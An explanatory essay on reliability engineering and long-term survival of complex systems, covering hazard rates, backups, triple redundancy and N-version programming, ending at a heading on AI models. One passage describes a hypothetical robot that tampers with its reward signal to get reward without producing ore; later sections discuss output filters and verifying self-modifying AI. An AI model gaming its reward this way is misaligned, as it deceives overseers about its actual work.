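# Why Complex Artificial Systems Are Hard to Make Robust and Long-Lived

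## What do reliability, robustness and survival mean for a machine?

Reliability engineering is the study of how and when artificial systems fail and what their designers can do about it. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the American standards agency, traces the field's methods to nineteenth-century insurers of ships and lives, who needed to set premiums. Engineers now apply the same methods to hard drives, aircraft engines, telephone networks and, more recently, AI systems. The hardest cases are systems with many interacting parts that have to work for a long time, in conditions their designers never tried, and sometimes despite people who want them to fail.

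Several similar terms in this field have different meanings. *Reliability* is the probability that a system does its intended job for a stated time under stated conditions. *Robustness* is its ability to keep working when conditions differ from those the designers expected. *Resilience* is its ability to recover or adapt after something goes wrong, and *maintainability* is how easily people can repair or modify it. The *operating envelope* is the range of conditions for which engineers designed and tested the system, including temperatures, loads, users and kinds of input.

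Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, uses a car to show the difference between reliability and robustness. Engineers could build a car that is 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track but might work only 10% of the time, or never, in cold rain. The numbers are illustrative, but even an accurate indoor figure could be useless to someone driving in the rain, and more indoor laps would not reveal the problem. Byrnes is concerned with advanced AI, which may have to work far outside any setting where people can safely test it. A machine can also be robust but unreliable, like an old tractor that starts two mornings out of three whatever the weather.

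Reliability and resilience differ in a similar way. Wang, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems*, use the example of a radio link carrying data packets. The link is reliable if it delivers all but one packet in 100,000 on time, and resilient if it detects lost packets and sends them again, even if it loses many. Usage is not settled, however. Wang and colleagues treat robustness as one component of resilience, the part that lets a system withstand a disturbance without changing its configuration. Distinguishing robustness from resilience is useful in practice because some machines can withstand almost any disturbance but are impossible to restart once they stop.

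*Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026) argues that resilience is a better measure than reliability for infrastructure, where disruption is unavoidable. Reliability counts only success or failure, while resilience also counts degraded operation and partial recovery. Resilience seems the right measure for a power grid, which can serve half a city while crews repair the rest. It is much less helpful for a parachute or the hardware of a deep space probe. Nobody can reach the probe to repair it, so its maintainability is close to zero, and its designers have to depend almost entirely on reliability and whatever recovery they can build in before launch.

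*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a reliability figure is meaningful only with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and documented evidence. Defining failure involves choices. Under the paper's scheme, an AI system fails if it reaches a correct answer through invalid reasoning, and succeeds if it notices that its reasoning is unsupported and hands the question to a person. Grading only the answers would reverse both results.

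### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three stages by which a system goes wrong, using words that overlap in ordinary speech. A *fault* is a cause, such as a defect or an outside disturbance. An *error* is the wrong internal state that the fault produces. A *failure* occurs when the service users receive departs from correct service.

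Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009), in *Principles of Computer System Design*, use a car tyre to explain how a fault leads to an error and then a failure. A weak patch in the casing is a fault, and it may have no effect for years. When the casing gives way, the tyre goes flat, and the car is in a wrong state, which is an error. If the driver misses an appointment as a result, the person waiting sees a failure. If the driver fits the spare in time, this *masks* the error, and the person waiting never learns of it. But the car now has no spare, and an observer who judges only by punctuality cannot know this. Saltzer and Kaashoek therefore want every fault-tolerant design to report the errors it masks.

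The chain repeats at each level of a system. The flat tyre has itself failed, and its failure is a fault in the larger system of car and driver. The chain can also stop early. A programmer who types "less than" where the program needs "less than or equal to" has created a fault, but it stays dormant until the two numbers being compared are equal. Avižienis and colleagues observe that most of the faults left in large, complex software are hard to reproduce because they become active only under rare combinations of internal state and outside requests. A system can therefore work well for years while containing many such faults.

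Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by a system's intended function, which may differ from its specification. A program can meet its specification and still fail its users because the specification's writers left something out. Often nobody notices the omission until it has done damage. Requirements can also be too strict. The original contract for AAS, a planned replacement for American air traffic control systems, allowed three seconds of complete outage a year; a new contract in 1994 allowed five minutes. Avižienis and colleagues use the change to illustrate how unjustifiably high targets drive up costs. The project failed, at a cost of $1.5 billion.

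### The survival curve

Engineers describe failure over time starting with the *survival curve*, R(t), the probability that a unit is still working at time t. The curve starts at 1 for a new unit and never rises. The *hazard rate* is the chance that a unit that has survived so far will fail in the next moment. NIST compares it to a speedometer reading because it applies to one instant and may differ a moment later.

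The condition "given survival so far" changes the numbers. In United Airlines' records for one type of Boeing 737 engine, 69.2% of engines reached 1,000 hours without failing and 63.9% reached 1,200, so 5.3% of all new engines failed between those two ages. Somebody about to fly with a 1,000-hour engine needs the rate among engines that reached 1,000 hours, 7.7% of which failed in the next 200.

In the simplest case, the hazard rate is a constant, λ. Then R(t) = e^(−λt), and the average life is 1/λ. If λ is 0.01 per hour, the average life is 100 hours, but 63% of units fail before then, because a few long-lived ones pull the average up. The *half-life*, the time by which half the units have failed, is ln 2/λ, or about 69 hours. A quarter remain after another 69 hours, and an eighth after 69 more. A unit that has lasted 500 hours is as likely as a new one to survive the next 100. This model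 suits failures that come from outside at a steady rate, such as those that stray particles of radiation cause in electronics.

Most products do age, and the traditional picture of their ageing is the *bathtub curve*, a plot of hazard rate against age. The rate starts high, as manufacturing defects cause failures, and falls over several weeks or months. It then stays flat for a long time, while failures are more or less random. Finally, it rises as materials wear out.

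The Weibull distribution can represent any one of these three phases. It sets R(t) = e^(−(t/α)^k), where α is a scale in hours and k, the *shape parameter*, controls how the hazard rate changes with age. The hazard falls when k is below 1, stays constant when k equals 1, and rises when k is above 1. *Hazard functions in reliability analysis*, a guide from the statistical software maker Minitab, gives errors in a computer program soon after its release as an example of a falling hazard.

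NIST gives the example of a car's fuel pump with k = 1.5 and α = 8,000 hours, in a car that runs 800 hours a year. About 30% of such pumps fail within five years. The table also includes two imaginary pumps with the same α but different values of k.

| Shape parameter k | Chance of failing in the first year | Chance of failing in the sixth year, after surviving five | Chance of failing within five years |
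|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (falling hazard) | 27.1% | 6.5% | 50.7% |
| 1 (constant hazard) | 9.5% | 9.5% | 39.3% |
| 1.5 (rising hazard) | 3.1% | 10.5% | 29.8% |

A buyer of used pumps would want the first kind, provided that somebody else had owned them for the first five years.

Real populations of machines follow the bathtub curve only loosely. Backblaze's *Are Hard Drives Getting Better?* (October 2025) compared failure rates by age among the cloud-storage company's own drives at three dates. In the 2013 data the rate peaked at 13.73% a year, when drives were a little over three years old. In 2025, with some 317,000 drives, the rate peaked at 4.25% a year at ten years and three months, and it was only about 1.3% for drives in their first year. The curve's high early failure rate had almost disappeared. Better drives probably explain part of the change, but the company also now retires many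 working drives before they can fail, and its 2013 fleet consisted of consumer drives, some of which staff had removed from their housings. The curve also assumes identical devices, independent failures and a constant environment, as Backblaze notes, and few real settings come closer to these conditions than data centres.

United Airlines had found a larger discrepancy decades earlier. Only 4% of the aircraft components it studied followed the bathtub curve, and 89% had no wear-out phase. Wear-out was typical of simple items such as tyres and brake pads. Most complex items did not start failing more often at any particular age, so replacing them on schedule did little good, and overhauling them could increase failures by bringing back the early failures of new equipment.

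### What counts as survival

Strictly, the hazard rate applies only to things that fail once and then leave the population. A car can be repaired and returned to use, so a breakdown doesn't necessarily mark its end. For repairable systems like this, engineers instead use the rate at which failures recur, as NIST explains. Before anyone can draw a survival curve for a large system, someone has to decide what counts as its end.

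That decision begins with a stated function. A satellite that still transmits a signal but no longer takes pictures has survived if its function is to be a beacon, but not if its function is to take pictures. The loss also has to be permanent. A grid that goes dark overnight and then recovers has had an *outage*, which Avižienis and colleagues define as a period of incorrect service that ends when correct service returns. No later performance can make up for a permanent loss, so a system that recovers from 99 breakdowns but not from the hundredth has ended.

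It can be unclear whether a repaired or copied system is still the same one. Each of Backblaze's drives fails only once, but the storage service, which opened in 2007, keeps running on new drives. Avižienis and colleagues point out that repair can count as fault tolerance within a larger system that includes the people doing the repairs. Under this broader definition, a short-lived machine is part of a long-lived institution, whose survival depends on technicians, suppliers and money as well as hardware.

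The question is harder to avoid with software, because an exact copy can start on another computer in seconds. If the copy counts as the same program, the program ends only when the last copy is gone or no machine can run it. For AI systems that modify themselves, Pan and colleagues propose treating every change the system retains as a repair that creates a new version, which engineers must then test again because evidence about the old version may no longer hold. Their proposal determines which evidence counts, but not whether the thousandth version is still the system that people originally decided to trust. Perhaps the most usable test of that is whether it still performs the stated function.

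### Time, conditions and opponents

A survival curve describes what happens as time passes and conditions stay much the same. If the car from Byrnes's example spends fifteen years on its dry indoor track, the seals harden, the tyres crack and the hazard rate rises, which engineers can measure and plan for. If the driver takes the car out into cold rain in its first week, age has nothing to do with how it performs, and a curve measured on the track does not apply.

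Avižienis and colleagues distinguish malicious faults, which people introduce to cause harm, from natural ones. They also compare an intruder who exploits a flaw to a physical disturbance that gets through a gap in the shielding. But radiation arrives at a rate that a designer can estimate, and a gap in the shielding doesn't make it arrive more often. A saboteur can study the car, learn that rain is a problem and wait for it, so a weakness that would otherwise matter on one day in a thousand matters on whichever day the saboteur chooses.

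## Why does a small yearly risk rule out a very long life?

Even without sabotage or changing conditions, a machine that faces the same small risk every year will eventually fail. Suppose it has a 99.9% chance of surviving each year, given that it survived the year before. Its chance of lasting a century is 0.999^100, or about 90%. Over 1,000 years the chance falls to 37%, and over 10,000 years to about 1 in 22,000. With any constant risk above zero, the chance of survival approaches zero, because each year multiplies it by the same number below 1. Making the yearly risk ten times smaller only slows the decline, so the chance of survival would reach 37% after 10,000 years instead of 1,000.

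Something that faces a constant risk of destruction will eventually be destroyed, but something whose risk falls over time may never be.

### When a machine could last forever

If a system's chance of failing in its first year is h₁, its chance of failing in its second year given that it survives the first is h₂, and so on, then its chance of surviving N years is the product (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_N).

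Logarithms turn this product into a sum. For any risk h between 0 and one half, −ln(1 − h) lies between h and 2h. So if H is the total of the first N yearly risks, the chance of surviving N years lies between e^(−2H) and e^(−H). If the total grows without limit, e^(−H) goes to zero, and so does the chance of survival. If the total never passes some fixed number, e^(−2H) stays above zero, and so does the chance of survival. A finite total allows only finitely many years with a risk above one half, and these reduce the final chance without making it zero, unless the machine is certain to fail in one of them. The machine can therefore have a positive chance of lasting forever only if its yearly risks have a finite sum.

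Even if the yearly risk falls over time, it may not fall fast enough to allow a very long life. Suppose the risk in year n is 1/(n + 1), so that the yearly chances of survival are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. When these are multiplied, each numerator cancels the denominator before it, so the chance of surviving N years is 1/(N + 1), which tends to zero. The sum of the risks grows slowly, reaching only about 6.5 after 1,000 years, but it grows without limit. If the risk is instead 1/(n + 1)², the yearly chances of survival are (1×3)/(2×2), (2×4)/(3×3), (3×5)/(4×4) and so on. After cancelling, the chance of surviving N years is (N + 2)/(2(N + 1)), which tends to one half, and the sum of the risks tends to about 0.64.

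| Risk in year n | Survives 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% | 0 |
| 1/(n + 1) | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0 |
| 1/(n + 1)² | 54.5% | 50.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50% |

The imaginary fuel pump with a shape parameter of 0.5 also has a hazard that falls with age, and it too is certain to fail eventually. Fewer than 1 in 20,000 such pumps would last 1,000 years.

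The risk 1/(n + 1) arises naturally from Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for learning from a track record. An observer who starts out knowing nothing about a machine's constant yearly risk, and has watched it survive n − 1 years, would use the rule to put the chance of failure in the next year at 1/(n + 1). After 999 good years, that chance would be only 1 in 1,001, but the observer should still expect the machine to fail eventually.

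Few designers need a machine to last forever. For a fixed lifetime and small yearly risks, the chance of survival is close to e^(−H), where H is the sum of the yearly risks. A machine has a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years if its yearly risks add up to about 0.105, however they are spread over that period.

### Survival by copying

In *Survival Strategies* (2008), David Eubanks, then at Coker College in South Carolina, applied the same product of conditional probabilities to anything whose survival can be defined, including electronic data, a species or a civilisation. He considered how a subject could keep raising those probabilities, for example by making copies.

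Even two copies make a large difference if the risk to each falls every year. If two independent machines each have a risk of 1/(n + 1) of failing in year n, the chance that both fail in that year is 1/(n + 1)². If the surviving machine can always replace the failed one before the next year, adding the second machine raises the system's chance of lasting forever from zero to one half.

Eubanks's model covers a harder case, in which the risk to each copy never falls. Suppose each copy has a 50% chance of loss every year, and the owner starts with one copy and adds another each year. The chance of losing every copy is 1/2 in the first year, 1/4 in the second and 1/8 in the third. These risks add up to 1, and the chance that there is always at least one surviving copy is about 0.289. Most of the danger comes early, so an owner who began with five copies would have a 94% chance. The calculation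 assumes n working copies at the start of year n, so the owner has to replace the lost ones, about half the stock each year, as well as add new ones. It also counts the survival of any single copy as success, which would probably suit the owner of an archive better than it would suit a person.

Adding one copy a year is more than enough. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) showed that the number of copies need only grow with the logarithm of time. If each copy has a 50% yearly risk of being lost, keeping 2 log₂ t copies in year t reduces the chance of losing them all that year to 1/t². This requires about 20 copies in year 1,000 and 40 in year one million. With half as many, the yearly risk would be 1/t, which has an infinite sum, so the owner would be certain to lose every copy eventually.

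All these results assume that the copies fail independently. If one event has even a 0.1% chance each year of destroying every copy, Eubanks's survival probability of 0.289 drops to about 0.11 after 1,000 years and eventually approaches zero, however many copies the owner makes. Sandberg and Armstrong expect such common-cause failures to become the main danger in practice, because a few dozen copies are very unlikely to all fail independently at the same time.

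Partial dependence between copies does less harm. If half the copies always survive or fail together and the rest are independent, the owner needs roughly twice as many, and logarithmic growth is still enough. The owner can also control some common causes of failure. For instance, the system that detects and replaces lost copies can go wrong, so Sandberg and Armstrong suggest running several independent ones, with a further system to replace any that break. Such measures don't help against an outside event that reaches every copy, and a large collection of backups may attract attackers.

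### Being many or being smart

Eubanks distinguishes two strategies for long survival: being many and being smart. Natural selection relies on large numbers of organisms that differ from one another, so a poison or drought that kills some will spare others. A single intelligent system, such as a civilisation or a lone machine, has no others to survive in its place, so it has to lower its risk by understanding its surroundings better and better.

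*Survival Strategies* illustrates the two with a survival game between a subject and its environment. The game uses zeros, ones and blanks, and playing a zero means death. The subject's behaviour must be computable. The paper describes what each strategy requires using a version of Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence.

In one simple game of this kind, the environment also makes either the one or the blank fatal on every turn. A population can survive without predicting which move is safe if half its members play one, half play blank, and the survivors double their numbers before the next turn. A lone player has to predict the safe move. If the safe moves alternate, it can learn the pattern if it survives the first few turns. If they follow no pattern, intelligence doesn't help, and the player's chance of lasting 20 turns is about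 one in a million.

A single system therefore depends on an environment that changes smoothly enough for it to predict the near future from past experience. Eubanks thinks it would have to devote most of its energy to observation, experiment and prediction. He considers relying on a single system workable, but relying on many systems more robust. He also suggests that the rarity of lasting single intelligences may help explain why nobody has found signs of alien civilisations.

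Experiments carry risks of their own. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines reinforcement learners, programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. It considers a very demanding kind, a learner that eventually acts as well as possible, from whatever position it has reached, in any environment that a computer could simulate. The paper proves that such a learner will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or become incapacitated, meaning that it no longer gets any recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. The proof assumes that the real environment does not offer near-perfect rewards forever.

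Suppose the learner has tried some course of action a hundred times without benefit. There is a possible environment that matches everything it has seen but gives maximum reward forever after the hundred-and-first attempt. A learner that must also do well in that environment can never give up on this action, or on any other that stays available. If one of these actions has a fixed chance ε of destroying the learner each time it is tried, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows, as with any constant risk.

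A learner can escape the dangers of exploring by leaving some questions unanswered. Cohen and colleagues describe a learner called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to a mentor. It consults the mentor less and less over time, and in the limit does at least as well as the mentor would. Eubanks's single intelligent system would need similar restraint, because the risks of its experiments add to all its other risks.

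### Can a system that rewrites itself rule out destroying itself?

Eubanks sees a further danger in the system's changes to itself. Parts wear out and conditions change, so to last indefinitely, a system must be able to replace anything in itself, including its rules. Suppose one of the rules is never to play zero. Before changing any other rule, the system has to verify that the change won't start a chain of later changes that removes this one. To do that, it would have to simulate every condition it might meet and every version of itself that might result. Eubanks argues that this would take a system more complex than the one being simulated.

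The paper then claims that the task is impossible in general because of Alan Turing's *halting problem*. Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. His proof is easy to adapt to the game. Suppose a programmer had a checker that could correctly predict from any player's code whether that player would ever play zero. A rival could then write a player that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite. It plays zero if the prediction is "never", and only ones if the prediction is "eventually". The checker is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist. *Rice's theorem* extends the result to any question about what a program computes, provided the answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

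Eubanks is right that no general method can determine whether a self-modifying robot will destroy itself. But a designer needs an answer for only one robot, and can choose which one to build. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) make this argument about AI in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI system always meets a given standard. Designers can still build an unlimited number of systems that provably meet it, by combining parts and operations already proved sound.

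One of their designs puts a filter on the system's output. The filter is a second program that judges each output and replaces any it rejects with an acceptable default. In Eubanks's game, it would turn every zero into a blank. A one-line proof shows that such a player never plays zero, however strange the program behind the filter becomes, as long as that program cannot alter the filter.

The filter can only check a move that the program behind it has produced, so that program must finish each calculation. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that even a model that always finishes can lose this guarantee when programmers run it in a loop as an agent. Their remedy is a counter that forces the whole system into a final state, which is no use for a machine meant to run for centuries. A time limit on each move would be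 better, because if every move finishes and leaves the filter intact, the guarantee carries over from one move to the next indefinitely.

Outside a game, survival rarely depends on avoiding just one forbidden symbol. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. A filter can stop a robot from sending a particular command to its motors, but someone has to know beforehand which commands are fatal.

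Gumbau Mezquita (2026) gives a stronger version of the self-modification argument in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. The paper treats self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. For a broad class of rules that can turn a safe program into an unsafe one, Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the next step will preserve safety. In reply to Melo and colleagues, Gumbau Mezquita argues that checking one finite machine may take impossibly long, and that no algorithm can check a safety claim across finite machines of every size, any of which a self-modifying system might become. The paper concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes.

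This conclusion goes further than the theorem. For example, a machine might answer every question with 1 and be upgraded by a rule that adds 2 to an odd answer but replaces an even answer with 0. The rule would ruin a machine that answers 2, but the machine that answers 1 will next answer 3, then 5, then 7. It changes with every upgrade, and it is easy to prove that it will never answer 0.

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem need not apply if designers limit a system to a small, fixed set of permitted changes, though this gives up some capacity to improve. Designers can also require a proof of safety with every change. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that answers correctly for every program, but it doesn't rule out one that accepts only changes with a valid proof. Such a checker will reject many harmless changes.

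Hard cases may also be rare. According to *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, in one standard model of computation, an algorithm can decide whether a program halts for a share of programs that approaches 100% as the programs get larger. Almost all of those programs run off the end of the tape that serves as their memory, so we can learn little from the result about programs that do useful work. Eubanks mentions a more relevant effort, a Microsoft project to build tools that could prove termination for 99.9% of the programs people write.

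### Omega and the chance of a fatal change

*Survival Strategies* also tries to put a probability on self-destruction, using a number that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined. *Omega* (Ω) is the chance that a computer will eventually halt if coin flips supply the bits of its program. Each halting program of L bits adds 2^(−L) to Ω. Eubanks multiplies the survival chances of any single intelligent system by 1 − Ω and calls this a "complexity tax". The size of the tax is unknown because nobody can compute Ω or even usefully estimate it.

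But Omega is the probability that a random program halts. A robot's control software is not random, and halting is different from self-destruction. Barmpalias (2017) explains in *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega* that Omega also has a different value for each universal machine, or roughly for each programming language. Some languages make it close to 0 and others close to 1, but a robot's prospects cannot depend on the language used to define Omega.

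Omega can also be estimated, at least for some machines. Calude, Dinneen and Shu found the exact first 64 binary digits of one Omega in *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness* by combining a search through programs of up to 84 bits with mathematical proofs. Even if the proposed reduction in the chance of survival were real, it would apply once, not every year, so it would make a very long life less likely without ruling it out, as Eubanks acknowledges.

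Without Omega, the argument depends on how often self-modification goes wrong. In *Is Intelligence Self-Limiting?*, Eubanks (2012) imagines a robot that mines asteroids and receives an internal reward for the ore it produces. As it learns more about its own design, it finds ways to get the reward for less ore. Eventually it writes false values directly into its reward system's inputs, and it keeps removing parts of itself until nothing functional remains. Eubanks conjectures that every upgrade in intelligence has some probability of causing this kind of decline, but calls the argument far from a mathematical proof.

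Omohundro (2008) expected self-modifying systems to behave differently. A system that changed its goals in the wrong way would spend its whole future working against its present goals, so it would have a strong reason to analyse every change carefully. Which view is right probably depends on the robot's goal. A robot that wants a high reading on the reward signal can get it by tampering, but one that wants ore and can foresee the effect of tampering has good reason to leave the signal alone.

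However, a robot with a reason to avoid mistakes can still make them. If it upgrades itself once a year, with a 0.1% chance of a fatal error each time, it has the same 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years as the machine with a constant yearly risk. To have any chance of lasting forever, it must either stop upgrading or improve its checks fast enough that the risks of all its future upgrades add up to a finite total.

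A proof can eliminate the risk of a specified error in the code, but only if the hardware runs the code as written. Suppose stray radiation has a one-in-a-million chance each year of corrupting the filter that turns zeros into blanks. Over 1,000 years, the risk adds up to about 0.1%, which most designers would accept. The yearly risk stays constant, and reducing it further would require spare copies of the filter that the same radiation is unlikely to corrupt together.

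## How much do spare copies help?

An archive survives if one copy survives, but a computer that runs several copies of a calculation also has to decide which result to use when they disagree. The part that decides can fail too. The mathematician John von Neumann took up this problem when computers still depended on thousands of vacuum tubes. His lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952, published in 1956) showed how to build a machine far more reliable than any of its parts.

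In von Neumann's model, every component has some small probability ε of giving the wrong output each time it operates, whatever the other components do. Uncorrected errors accumulate. Suppose a memory cell stores one bit by passing it round a loop, with a 0.5% chance of flipping it on each pass. After 100 passes the bit has only a 68% chance of being right, and after 1,000 it is no better than a coin toss. Gács (1986), working later on the same problem, noted that information decays wherever it is stored, so a machine has to maintain it actively.

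Von Neumann corrected errors with a component that takes three inputs and outputs whichever value at least two of them share. If each input is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, then at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. Voting therefore reduces an error rate of 10% to 2.8%, plus roughly the component's own error rate, ε. If ε is small, repeated voting keeps errors near ε. If ε is one sixth or more, each round of voting makes the signal worse, until it carries no information.

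A machine that votes this way can never be more reliable than the last component before its output. Each extra step in the calculation also roughly triples the number of parts the machine needs. Von Neumann estimated that a 160-step calculation would need more parts than there are electrons in the universe.

*Multiplexing*, a scheme that needs less hardware, replaces every wire with a bundle of wires carrying the same signal, and every component with many copies. In von Neumann's design, a bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its wires are on and "no" if at most 7% are. Anything in between is a malfunction. After each operation, a restoring stage shuffles the wires and takes a majority vote in each group of three. If 20% of the wires are wrong, one round of voting leaves about 10% wrong and another leaves about 3%, apart from any new errors. Shuffling is necessary because wires from the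 same component share its errors, so a vote among them would not correct those errors.

If components err 0.5% of the time, an operation malfunctions about 3% of the time with bundles of 1,000 wires, and about 3 times in 10 billion with bundles of 10,000. Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 wires to average eight hours between errors. He accepted that this was impractical with the technology of his time. He also called the fixed error probability unrealistic, and thought it more realistic to let errors depend on one another.

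### Two out of three

Engineers usually settle for *triple modular redundancy*, which means three copies of a unit and a vote. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, analysed it for space and military computers that nobody could repair during operation. If each unit works with probability r, independently, the system works when all three units do, with probability r³, or when exactly two do, with probability 3r²(1 − r). Together these give

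R = 3r² − 2r³.

If r is 0.9, R is 0.972, so the chance of failure drops from 10% to 2.8%. But if r is 0.4, R is 0.352, so a single unit is more reliable. R and r are equal at 0.5. Lyons and Vanderkulk therefore recommended redundancy as an addition to good components and simple design, and warned that it could make an unreliable system worse.

Since r falls with time, three units that start out more reliable than one will eventually be less reliable. The table compares the two setups when each unit has a constant hazard rate of 0.01 per hour, and so an average life of 100 hours.

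| Hours of operation | One unit still works | Three units with a vote still work |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.5% | 97.5% |
| 69 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 36.8% | 30.6% |
| 200 | 13.5% | 5.0% |

The three-unit system lasts 83 hours on average, five sixths as long as a single unit. Any of the three units can fail first, so the first failure comes after 33 hours on average. The other two must then both keep working to outvote the broken one, and one of them fails after another 50 hours on average. Without repair, triple redundancy is much better suited to a ten-hour flight than to a system that must run for a long time.

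Replacing failed units raises the system's average life from 83 hours to roughly 1,750 if a crew takes an average of one hour per replacement, because a second unit will fail during only about 2% of repairs. But the crew has to know that a unit has failed, so the system must report the errors that the vote masks.

When a machine can't be repaired, designers can divide it into modules, build three copies of each, and add circuits that take a majority vote of the copies' outputs. Lyons and Vanderkulk considered a computer that had to run for as long as its average life, which it would do only 37% of the time. Dividing it into 60 modules, each in triplicate, raises the figure to 95%, because two failures now do harm only if they hit the same module. This assumes perfect voting circuits. If the circuits for each module are 99.9% reliable, reaching 95% takes 67 modules. The highest achievable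 figure is then 98.8%, with about 1,000 modules and six times as much equipment as the original computer. With more modules than that, the additional voting circuits cause more failures than they prevent.

### Causes that reach every copy

Engineers often allow for common-cause failures with the *beta-factor model*. It assumes that a fraction β of each unit's failures come from causes that disable all the units together, and that the rest are independent. Suppose each of two units has a 0.01 chance of failing during a mission and β is 10%. Then the chance that a shared cause disables both units is 0.001, and the chance that a given unit fails from its own causes is 0.009. The chance that both fail is about 0.001 + 0.009², or 0.00108, which is about eleven times what it would be if all failures were independent.

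| Number of units | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 10% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |

A third unit reduces the risk by only about 7%, and a fourth does almost nothing. Cutting the shared fraction from 10% to 5% would nearly halve the risk for two units. A designer who already has two units should therefore usually spend money on separating them, for instance with different power supplies, rooms and maintenance crews, before buying a third.

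Physically separating the copies does not protect against a flaw in their design. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. In software, the fraction of failures that copies share can be close to 100%, because identical programs given the same input fail in the same way, as the main and backup units on the first Ariane 5 rocket did.

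### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*N-version programming* is meant to avoid this problem by having separate people write several programs from the same specification. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two such programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish railways used two for signalling in the Gothenburg area. If the programs disagreed, the aircraft's system disconnected and the crew could still land using backup procedures, while the railway's signals turned red. Two versions are enough if the system can stop safely when they disagree. A system that has to keep working needs at least three, so that a majority can outvote the one that is wrong.

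Knight and Leveson tested engineers' common assumption that separately written programs would fail independently. They had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, work separately to write programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. It also had to pass 200 randomly generated tests, with a different set for each program so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on one million more inputs. For each input, they compared 241 results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

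The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. Given their failure rates, if they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed together. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence.

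About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs, and in their preliminary analysis every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. One task was to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which a program can do by measuring the angle at one of the points. More than one student allowed for an angle of zero but forgot that 180 degrees also gives a straight line. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for either fault.

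In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee published a model that explains how programs written by people who never communicate can fail on the same inputs: some inputs are hard for everyone. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input x. The probability that one version fails is the average of θ over all inputs. The probability that two versions both fail is the average of θ², which equals the square of the average of θ plus the variance of θ. Their failures are therefore independent only if every input is equally hard.

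For example, suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each version has a 10% chance of failing on any of them, and that no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 0.1% of inputs overall. Two independent versions would fail together once in a million inputs, but these two fail together once in 10,000. Knight and Leveson's students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem they had found hardest.

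The same mathematics shows that if two teams use methods that tend to fail on different inputs, their programs may fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Keeping the teams apart isn't enough to achieve this, so someone has to find two such methods.

Algirdas Avižienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several former students objected that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults in the experiment's programs. In a six-version study at UCLA, the programmers had removed 82 faults before the programs were accepted, and only one pair of faults was identical. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that counting identical faults doesn't show whether programs fail independently, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The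 UCLA team had not published the failure rates needed to test independence. A NASA-led study of 20 programs, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, tested for independence. According to Knight and Leveson, its development method was close to UCLA's, and it also found that failures were not independent.

Diversity does help, though, and the best evidence comes from its critics. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a single program failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and a vote among three failed on 0.004%, about 18 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about 0.0001%. In the NASA study, voting reduced failures from 0.6% to 0.02%. Gains of this size could justify the cost of extra versions for some systems, unless spending the same money on more testing of a single version would achieve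 as much. But they are far too small to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, the level that American aviation regulators expected for critical systems in airliners.

### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

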